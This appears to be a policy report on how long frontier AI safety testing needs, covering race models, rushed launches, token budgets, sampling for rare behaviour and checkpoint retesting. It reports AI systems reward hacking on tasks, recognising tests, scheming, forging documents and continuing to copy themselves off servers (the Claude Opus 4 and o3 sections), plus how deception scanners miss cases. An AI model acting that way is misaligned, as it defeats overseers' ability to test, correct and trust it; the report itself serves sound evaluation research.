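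The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Lowering its safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival's win. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety.

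When two teams compete with enmity and µ both set to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

The teams' knowledge of one another changes the result. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
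|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. When every team has full information, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer gains by competing. The winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time.

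Frontier developers know a good deal about how close their rivals are. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00. The theoretical model predicts the least caution when leads are this narrow, but nobody can convert these scores into the model's units, so they can't be used to calculate a probability of disaster. The finding doesn't justify keeping testing dates secret, because a rival can learn very little about what a system can do from the length of its test.

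In the two-company example, making each company bear its own losses was enough to stop the hurrying. Liability would do little to restrain teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the winner already loses everything in a disaster and still cuts safety because losing to a rival may be nearly as bad. Less hostility between the teams would help. Fewer competitors would also help in most cases, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding competitors lowers the risk.

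These percentages follow from the assumptions that teams race once, trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and have no customers or regulators, so they are not forecasts. In today's market, the company in second place can still sell its AI model, so most ordinary releases look more like the two-company example. The one-winner model is more relevant if a company believes that the first to automate AI research will gain a lead nobody can close.

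### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal cited three people familiar with the matter, who said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through testing to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

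The release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. Testers compressed the work into one week, despite complaints from employees. Staff expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company seemed to treat the procedure as an afterthought.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the newspaper a fuller account. He had realised that time would be tight, so in April he spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that there would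 be little time to analyse the results.

He said one week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Nine months after the article, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to test o3.

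OpenAI and its critics agree on the main facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. The preparation was sensible, because dry runs and advance bookings let testers spend more of the week testing, and the fallback gave OpenAI something to release if the new version failed. But the plan was suited to a clearly alarming result, and the advisers had little time to interpret an ambiguous one.

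OpenAI set the May date before it had tested the model, but the article doesn't explain why its leaders chose May, so the case doesn't show that a competitor forced the decision. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work to meet a product's shipping date.

### Arguments for launching sooner

Slower releases can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, but he also says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. This is a serious argument against long delays but a weaker one against four weeks of testing, because a drug discovered with a new model would still have to go through trials. However, small delays could add up over many releases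 if the developer can't train the next model while testers finish with the current one.

In cybersecurity, the benefit can be more immediate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that the company had defended itself with AI, and had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He was complaining about restrictions, not late launches, but defenders also can't use a tool that is still being tested. A developer can reduce this problem by giving selected defenders early access to the model.

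Faster testing would reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests. OpenAI had automated some of its tests by the time of o3, and if automation cuts a test from four weeks to two days, a company gains very little by skipping it. Automation would do less to shorten the first search for an unknown danger. A person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central.

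Customers may also reward caution. An opinion piece in the Observer points out that large companies already require stronger controls on security and reliability before they use AI widely. In the worked example, hurrying beat waiting by only 1, so waiting would become the better choice if customers gave the company that waits an extra benefit of more than 1. But the same piece says that commercial incentives reward being first, so its author evidently does not expect customers alone to solve the problem.

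Amodei (2026) makes a similar case about recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and he gives no example of a rival testing for longer as a result. He also admits that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading accelerates the whole field.

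The hardest argument to answer is that rivals would launch anyway. In the worked example, if B hurries, A can't prevent the expected loss of 4 from B's launch, but it can still avoid adding another 4 of its own. The argument is stronger when B's model is just as capable and less safe, because A's delay would then send customers to the more dangerous product.

Whether competition is a good reason to shorten testing depends largely on how close the rival is. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. Openly downloadable models trail closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. A four-week test is much shorter than either gap, so fear of Chinese or open models is a poor reason to refuse one. American developers compete much more closely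 with each other, so their fear of losing customers to one another is more realistic.

### What company heads said in September 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development at all frontier companies together. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

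Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He wrote that pacing means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training, he wrote. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators. He argued that limiting the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry, some forms of which would be legally difficult without government support. One difficulty is competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside the developers that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny.

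OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at the company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Musk's narrower approach would be enough for testing before public release, but it would not protect a company from a model its own staff were already using.

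On 23 September, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too great to slow down. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each release is safe, according to The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*. He also said that no leader, company or nation could manage the risks alone.

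Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected part of this account. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he told the same meeting that citizens and governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices" the companies had made. Karpf is suspicious for another reason, which is that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower race, and a general slowdown suits whichever company is in front. That gives Amodei a motive, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

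Bengio has the better case on testing. A single company can't set the industry's pace, but it can wait four weeks for test results without anyone's permission if it accepts the lost sales. Amodei himself says, in the November sequel to his essay, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, at least one leading developer has been able to afford some delay.

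## Estimating how much time an evaluation needs

A developer willing to wait for test results still has to decide how long to wait. The 20 business days in the European code of practice are a reasonable default, but the time an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to find out, how much it has prepared and how fast it can query the model.

Few evaluators have published estimates. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was piloting three tiers of testing. The light tier used only automated tests, which AISI expected to take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results. The standard tier added manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming, and took one to two weeks. The elevated tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, took several weeks. A concerning result in one tier triggered the next.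 If the light tests took three days, the standard ones a week and the elevated ones three weeks, a model that triggered every tier would need 23 business days of testing. These estimates are out of date, because today's models can work on much longer tasks than those of 2024.

### What sets the length of each step

The evaluator first has to get the model working, which requires a login, a usage quota and a scaffold that suits the way the model calls tools. The evaluator also has to check that its copy of the model performs as it should. A wrongly configured prompt template or compressed weights can weaken a model without producing an error, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formed by nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing early results with the developer's reported scores.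 How long this setup takes depends mostly on how quickly the developer answers questions.

In the trial runs, the evaluator tries a few tasks, fixes what breaks and moves to a larger batch, until it trusts the set-up enough for a full run. An experienced team with a familiar test may need only a day for this.

Elicitation is the hardest step to schedule because it goes in rounds, and nobody can tell at the start how many rounds will keep raising the score. In each round, staff change the prompt, tools or scaffold, run the agent on some tasks, read the failures and decide what to change next. Each round depends on the results of the one before, so if a round takes a day, seven rounds take seven days.

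The evaluator also has to tune the agent on different tasks from those used for the final score, or it may overestimate the model's abilities. The International Network suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point. In a suite of 200 tasks, that is 40 to 60, so an evaluator that wants to score all 200 needs a separate set for tuning.

After the main runs, staff read transcripts to find out why the model succeeded or failed. Some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as those caused by a crashed tool or a bug in the task. Evaluators call these spurious, fix the cause and repeat the runs. It helps to write down beforehand what will count as spurious. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* says that treating real failures as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is.

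Some results also need expert review. A second model can mark an answer against a rubric, but a virologist may have to judge whether an unusual protocol would work, and the schedule then depends on when the virologist is available. Finally, staff write the report and the developer checks it for mistakes and confidential details.

Some of these steps can overlap. For instance, staff can read the first transcripts while other runs continue. But the main runs have to wait for elicitation to finish, because a later change to the scaffold would make their scores out of date.

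### How long the runs take

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 200 tasks, runs each one eight times, and allows 2 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. That makes 1,600 runs and up to 3.2 billion tokens. If the developer's quota is 1 million tokens a minute, the runs take up to 3,200 minutes, or 2.2 days around the clock. At 100,000 tokens a minute, they take up to 22 days.

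| Tokens per run | Total for 1,600 runs | Days at 1 million a minute | Days at 100,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.2 billion | 2.2 | 22 |
| 10 million | 16 billion | 11 | 111 |
| 50 million | 80 billion | 56 | 556 |

These are upper limits, because many runs finish before they use their whole allowance. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 each, 1,600 runs would cost $16,000. The quota may limit an evaluator with that budget more than money does, so it's worth agreeing on the quota before access begins.

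An evaluator can save time by running every task with a low token limit and repeating only the hardest ones with a high limit. Running 20 tasks four times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, uses at most 4 billion tokens, which takes 2.8 days at the higher quota.

An agent may reread its own transcript at every step, so the time estimate depends on whether the quota counts everything the model reads or only what it writes. A larger quota doesn't shorten a single run, because the agent has to finish one step before it starts the next. At 50,000 tokens a minute, a run of 50 million tokens takes almost 17 hours.

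### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs to reduce that figure to 5%, which takes *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs, or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs to find. At 2 million tokens each, those runs take 4.2 days with the higher quota and 42 days with the lower one.

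The 1,600 runs in the example would have an 80% chance of revealing such a behaviour. If they reveal nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs less often than about once in 530 runs. If the people or software reading the transcripts catch only half the cases, the evaluator needs twice as many runs.

The formula can mislead when a behaviour depends on the task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks. By the formula, an evaluator would need about 410 runs to be fairly sure of seeing this. But METR found all eight cases in 24 runs of two tasks, and none in the other 1,063 runs. An evaluator who left out those two tasks might have run the rest of the suite hundreds of times and found nothing, while eight runs of either one would have had a 96% chance of revealing the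 cheating. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the same model cheated in 39 of 128 runs.

An evaluator looking for unknown misbehaviour should add different tasks before repeating existing ones. Writing new tasks takes staff time, whereas repeating tasks mostly takes computing time.

More access to the model could reduce the number of runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token can estimate how likely some behaviours are without sampling repeatedly. This works best when the behaviour is a single short answer, such as yes or no. It would help much less with an agent that might misbehave at any of several hundred steps.

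### A 20-day plan, cut to five

The plan below is for a hypothetical team of four evaluators with a finished suite of 200 tasks, a separate set of tasks for tuning, and a quota of 1 million tokens a minute. Day 1 is a Monday. The plan covers only the testing window, not the time the developer needs to make a decision.

| Step | 20-day plan | Five-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access and checking the model | Days 1–2 | Morning of day 1 |
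| Trial runs | Day 3 | Afternoon of day 1 |
| Elicitation and scaffold work | Days 4–10 | Day 2 |
| Main runs | Weekend after day 10, eight per task | Overnight into day 3, three per task |
| Reading transcripts | Days 11–13 | Days 3–4 |
| Repeating failed runs, and hard tasks with more tokens | Evening of day 13 to the weekend | None |
| Expert judgement | Days 14–16 | None |
| Reading the repeated runs and writing the report | Days 16–18 | Morning of day 5 |
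| Developer's review and delivery | Days 19–20 | Afternoon of day 5 |

The five-day plan loses the most in elicitation, which falls from seven days to one. If the first scaffold suits the model poorly, the team will probably have to report the resulting score anyway. With no time to repeat runs, the team must either count spurious failures as real ones or drop them and leave gaps in the results.

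The shorter plan also reduces the main runs from 1,600 to 600. A model that solves a particular task one time in five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but a 49% chance in three. The chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs falls from 80% to 45%. The shorter plan also leaves out the 50-million-token attempts at the hardest tasks and the expert review of answers that the automatic grader may have misjudged.

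Most of these cuts make the model look weaker or better behaved than it is. A five-day test can still show that a model can do something dangerous, since one verified success is enough, but it is much worse at showing that a model can't. A developer with only five days should therefore give more weight to an alarming result than to a reassuring one, and should not use a low score as its main reason for leaving out safeguards.

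### Evidence that more effort changes the result

After testing o1-preview and o3, METR was unsure how much more either model could do. According to Windows Central, GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangers. The o1-preview and GPT-4 cases are now old, and the GPT-4 case does not prove that a search takes two months, because the people who found the dangers may have joined late or been testing something else until then.

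After testing o3 in April 2025, METR concluded that capability testing before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (quoted in TechCrunch).

None of these cases shows how much higher the scores would have gone with more time. AISI has measured part of this effect by varying the number of tokens per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten runs per task and far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could also submit several answers to the same task. The table gives the average gain beyond the usual token budget, measured from the upper end where that budget was a range.

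| Benchmark | Usual tokens per run | Tokens allowed here | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
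| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. A person using the model to answer a hard question would rarely have that feedback, but a hacker often would, because it's usually obvious whether a break-in has worked.

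The hacking results are also the most worrying. In AISI's work with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes 80% of the time. For the models best at hacking, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about two hours to 14. Safeguards based on the two-hour estimate would have been designed for a much less capable model.

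Until recently, evaluators had reason to think such limits were harmless. In a 2025 discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said METR had set its 2-million-token limit high enough not to hold models back, since earlier agents stopped improving well before that, but that the choice was "possibly outdated by now". AISI reports that recent models did better on software tasks too when it raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The small software gains in the table are measured from budgets that were already large.

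AISI's experiments varied the number of tokens but not the number of days. Using more tokens delays the results only if the quota is too small to cover them. The experiments also used only one simple scaffold, so they don't show how much a week of skilled work on the scaffold would add.

### Why evaluations are getting longer

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At 1 billion tokens a run, eight runs of one week-long task would use two and a half times as many tokens as the whole 200-task example. AISI has checked this pattern only for hacking and software. Efficiency is also improving, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens to solve a task on four of six benchmarks. So far, though, models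 have been taking on longer tasks quickly enough to outweigh that saving.

Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest would take a person 12 hours. Once a model solves everything in a suite, the score shows only that the model's limit is higher. To find that limit, the evaluator has to write harder tasks and have people attempt them to measure their difficulty. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task, measuring the difficulty of that task alone takes 120 hours of skilled work. Few testing windows are long enough for that, so evaluators have to do this work before the model arrives.

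Models that recognise tests create more work for evaluators. An evaluator has to look for signs of recognition in the transcripts, then make its scenarios more realistic and run them again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so transcripts alone can't rule out recognition. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the extra experiments needed to deal with this problem.

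### What preparation and automation can save

Evaluators can do a lot before they have the model. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which a team agrees on its experiments and drafts the results report before working with the model. The team can also build the test environments, book experts and rehearse on the previous model, which gives it scores to compare with the new model's.

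Attacks can also be reused. For its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI had people write jailbreaks against early versions of the model, then ran the same jailbreaks on o1-preview. Old results are less reusable than old tests because an evaluator can't assume that a new model will pass or fail the same tasks as the last one. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

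Whether automation can make up for short testing windows depends on which steps it speeds up. The main runs are already automated, and in the 20-day plan they take place over a weekend, so doubling their speed would not finish the report any sooner. With a quota of 100,000 tokens a minute, the same runs would take 22 days, longer than the whole plan, but a larger quota would fix that.

Reading transcripts is a better target for saving time. At ten minutes each, 1,600 transcripts would take one person 267 hours, or about 33 working days. The four evaluators in the plan could read roughly a third of them in their three days. If a second model scanned all 1,600 and flagged 5% as suspicious, reading those 80 would take 13 hours. Reading another 100 at random, to see what the scanner missed, would take 17 hours. The team could finish in about a day, and the scanner would have checked every run.

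The random sample matters because a scanner's mistakes are hard to see. For the same o1 system card, OpenAI used a model to scan 102,443 of o1-preview's answers, and the reasoning behind them, for deception. The scanner flagged 811, or 0.8%. On a small set of labelled examples, it had been right 92% of the time. Wrongly flagging 8% of honest answers would have produced about 8,000 flags, so the false alarm rate on ordinary answers must have been much lower. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many deceptive answers the scanner missed. To estimate that, people still have to read enough of the unflagged answers, and they have to read more when deception is rare.

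Elicitation is harder to automate. Software can try hundreds of prompts overnight and keep the best, and the International Network accepts this as a method. It works when the evaluator already has a reliable way to score the results. It helps less when the scoring is wrong, or when the model fails because it needs a tool that nobody has thought to provide. AI agents may become good at spotting such problems, but if an agent runs on a model from the same family as the one being tested, the evaluator would have to consider whether to trust its assessment of that model's capabilities.

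AISI is also trying to predict results at high token limits from runs with lower limits. On its hacking tasks, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, so a forecast is possible in principle, but it is hard to know where the improvement will stop. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. A forecast based on the older models would have underestimated the newer ones.

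In the 20-day plan, a scanner could save two days of reading, and drafting the report beforehand could save one day of writing. If software also halved the seven days of elicitation, the whole evaluation would take 13 or 14 business days, which is still more than twice the five days that many evaluators would be glad to get.

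## Choosing which version to test, and when to test again

An early checkpoint may differ from the released model, while the launch candidate may exist for only a few days before release. Testing several versions eases this problem, but the developer and evaluator then have to decide which tests to run on each version and how to tell, after each change, whether earlier results still hold.

### What can change after a test

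Changing a model after testing it can make the test result wrong, whether the change alters the weights (the numbers set during training) or only the settings or software around them. The released model may be safer or more dangerous than the result suggests.

| What changes | Results it can invalidate | How an old result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning | Capability and alignment | The model may have gained abilities, learned to exploit graders or lost a bad habit |
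| Refusal training | Safeguards, and capability if the tested model refuses | Old jailbreak results look too bad if refusals got stronger, and too good if staff relaxed them to help more users |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) | Alignment and safeguards | The model may behave better or worse |
| Tools and scaffold | Capability and alignment | Old capability scores are usually too low, and a new tool gives the model new ways to do harm |
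| Classifiers | Safeguards | Old results look too bad if the developer added a classifier, and too good if it loosened one to reduce false alarms |
| Reasoning effort | All three | More reasoning usually raises capability, and it can strengthen or weaken refusals |

A model's settings alone can have a large effect on test results. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that at least one jailbreak from a standard set worked on 18.2% of harmful prompts when the model answered without extended reasoning, and on 2.2% when it reasoned at length first. Both modes use the same weights, but an evaluator who tested only the model with extended reasoning would have underestimated its vulnerability without it by a factor of eight.

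A new scaffold can change capability results just as sharply. On one automated test of AI research skills, Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance. Classifiers can also reverse a safeguard result. When Anthropic repeated its biology prompts on Opus 4 with extra protections switched on, those protections blocked every harmful answer.

The effects of further training are harder to predict. Anthropic found that some Opus 4 snapshots did better on tests related to weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work, so a later checkpoint is not always a stronger version of an earlier one. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) warns that the production model's scores may "vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt, but the jailbreak figures for Opus 4 suggest that the variation can be larger.

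### Which version suits which test

Testing only an early checkpoint does not delay a launch, and it gives the evaluator time to build new tests and study failures. A dangerous capability found this way is probably still present at launch, because later safety training tends to hide abilities without removing them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that adversarial testing often finds harmful capabilities still accessible despite shallow changes in behaviour. A low capability score is less likely to remain accurate at launch, since further training may add the missing skill. An alignment result, whether good or bad, may also no longer hold by then.

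A developer can instead test a series of checkpoints. For Opus 4, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. It generally repeated every dangerous-capability test on each and gave decision-makers all the scores. Using the highest score is a cautious way to judge capability, as long as the release candidate is among the versions tested. Using the worst score doesn't work for alignment, because it may come from a snapshot that nobody will use. Testing a series also shows how much scores normally change from one checkpoint to the next, which helps the developer judge later whether a change is unusual. The main drawback is having to repeat slow tests, such as expert red teaming, on every version.

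Developers can also measure capabilities on a helpful-only model and safeguards on the launch candidate. This lets the longest capability tests begin before the developer finishes refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends giving outside assessors a model with limited safety training for capability tests and one with representative safeguards for adversarial tests. Charnock and colleagues add that turning off the classifiers as well helps evaluators estimate the upper limit of a dangerous capability.

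Helpful-only models have limits too. Anthropic found that the helpful-only Opus 4 still planned to hold back detail in about 2% of its reasoning transcripts on a test about making influenza virus. A helpful-only model also goes out of date if the main model learns new skills after the two separate. It can't replace the launch candidate in alignment tests, because removing the safety training changes the behaviour those tests measure.

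Testing only the launch candidate removes most doubt about whether the results apply to the released model, but it delays the release and reveals problems when they are most expensive to fix. This option suits a small update for which the evaluator already has working tests.

For a major release, it makes sense to combine these approaches. The evaluator can build and rehearse its tests on an early checkpoint, measure capabilities on a late helpful-only model, and use the last days before release to test safeguards and alignment and compare the launch candidate with the earlier versions.

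### The warning about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot forged legal documents or tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

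Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour and attributed much of it to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. For example, an early snapshot searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when the prompt gave it the role of a shopping assistant for illegal markets. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. They restored it, but also needed to make several other changes to training. Anthropic reported that the released model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

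When Opus 4 believed that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, too late to work fully, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour an immediate threat because it trusted its security to stop such an attempt.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model before the launch, so it checked that version using similar scenarios in its own automated audits. It concluded from these that the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

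Some readers thought Apollo should have tested the model again. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo for the final version. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, argues that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first, because one severe fault can hide subtler ones. This is a good reason to retest after a major repair. The post also accepts that releasing a model earlier has value, because anyone can then evaluate it.

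Apollo Research eventually compared the two versions. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published about four weeks after the launch, describes seven tasks run in two settings. In one, the prompt told the model to pursue a goal because nothing else mattered. In the other, the prompt gave a goal without that pressure, except in one task, where it gave none.

| Setting | Tasks on which the released model schemed less | Tasks on which it schemed more | Overall rate |
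|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure to pursue the goal | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No pressure | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |

The released model had improved in only one setting, and even there it schemed more than any of the Claude Sonnet models. Anthropic's assurance before the launch was therefore somewhat too optimistic, at least when the released model is compared with Anthropic's other models.

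The results also don't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming, the repair should have helped most with the prompts that most strongly told the model to pursue a goal, but Apollo found no significant change there. This may be because an instruction to put one goal above everything else isn't openly harmful, so training a model to resist harmful prompts may not cover it.

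Apollo Research has since had doubts about its advice and remains unsure whether it was too cautious. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which protections the company planned to add. It now says it should have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment, which is roughly what Anthropic did. An evaluator giving such a warning should also name the tests to repeat on the final model and the results that would resolve its concern.

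### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

METR had access only to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. It ran quick experiments with a scaffold designed for a different model, o1, and the results seemed consistent with the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI ran automated dangerous-capability tests during training, on early post-trained checkpoints, and again on the launched model, but METR had no chance to repeat its experiments on the launched model.

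OpenAI also reused difficult prompts from earlier red teaming instead of having people red-team GPT-4.5 directly, reasoning that recent models had not yet mastered those prompts. Reusing them makes it easier to compare models and checkpoints, but is unlikely to reveal a weakness that only the new model has.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It named nine outside groups but did not say which of them tested both or how long they had the final version. Even so, this arrangement is better than the one for GPT-4.5, because an evaluator with both versions can measure the difference instead of relying on the developer's assurance that they are similar.

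Apollo has also tested versions closer to launch in its more recent work for OpenAI. Its *Scheming research* describes near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, which Apollo compared with previous checkpoints. However, "near-final" and "representative" have no agreed definitions, and an evaluator may not know what the developer changed afterwards. xAI was more precise about Grok 4, telling the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests.

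For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so its staff could reproduce them and compare snapshots with the final model. This saves the evaluators time and is much better than not checking, but it leaves the company to decide whether a problem has gone away.

### A retesting procedure

The developer and the evaluator can agree on the following steps before testing begins.

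1. Identify the exact version. The developer computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and gives it to the evaluator. Both sides also record the system prompt, tools, classifier versions and reasoning effort. At launch, the developer computes the hash again. If engineers have compressed the weights to make the model cheaper to run, the hash will differ, and the evaluator should treat this as a change to test.
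2. Choose a small fixed set of tasks covering capabilities, safeguards and alignment. Most should be tasks that the early checkpoint sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because those are the most sensitive to small changes. A few should be tasks it always fails, to catch a jump in ability. The people training the model should not see the set.
3. Run the set on both versions with the same software and settings. Comparing new scores with old ones isn't enough, because a repaired tool or a different grader could look like a change in the model. The developer must therefore keep the early checkpoint available.
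4. Before anyone sees the scores, write down the difference that will trigger full retesting. Some changes should trigger it whatever the scores are, such as new training on a dangerous subject, a powerful new tool or the removal of a safeguard.
5. Freeze the launch candidate when the final comparison begins. If engineers change it after that, the clock restarts for every test the change could affect.

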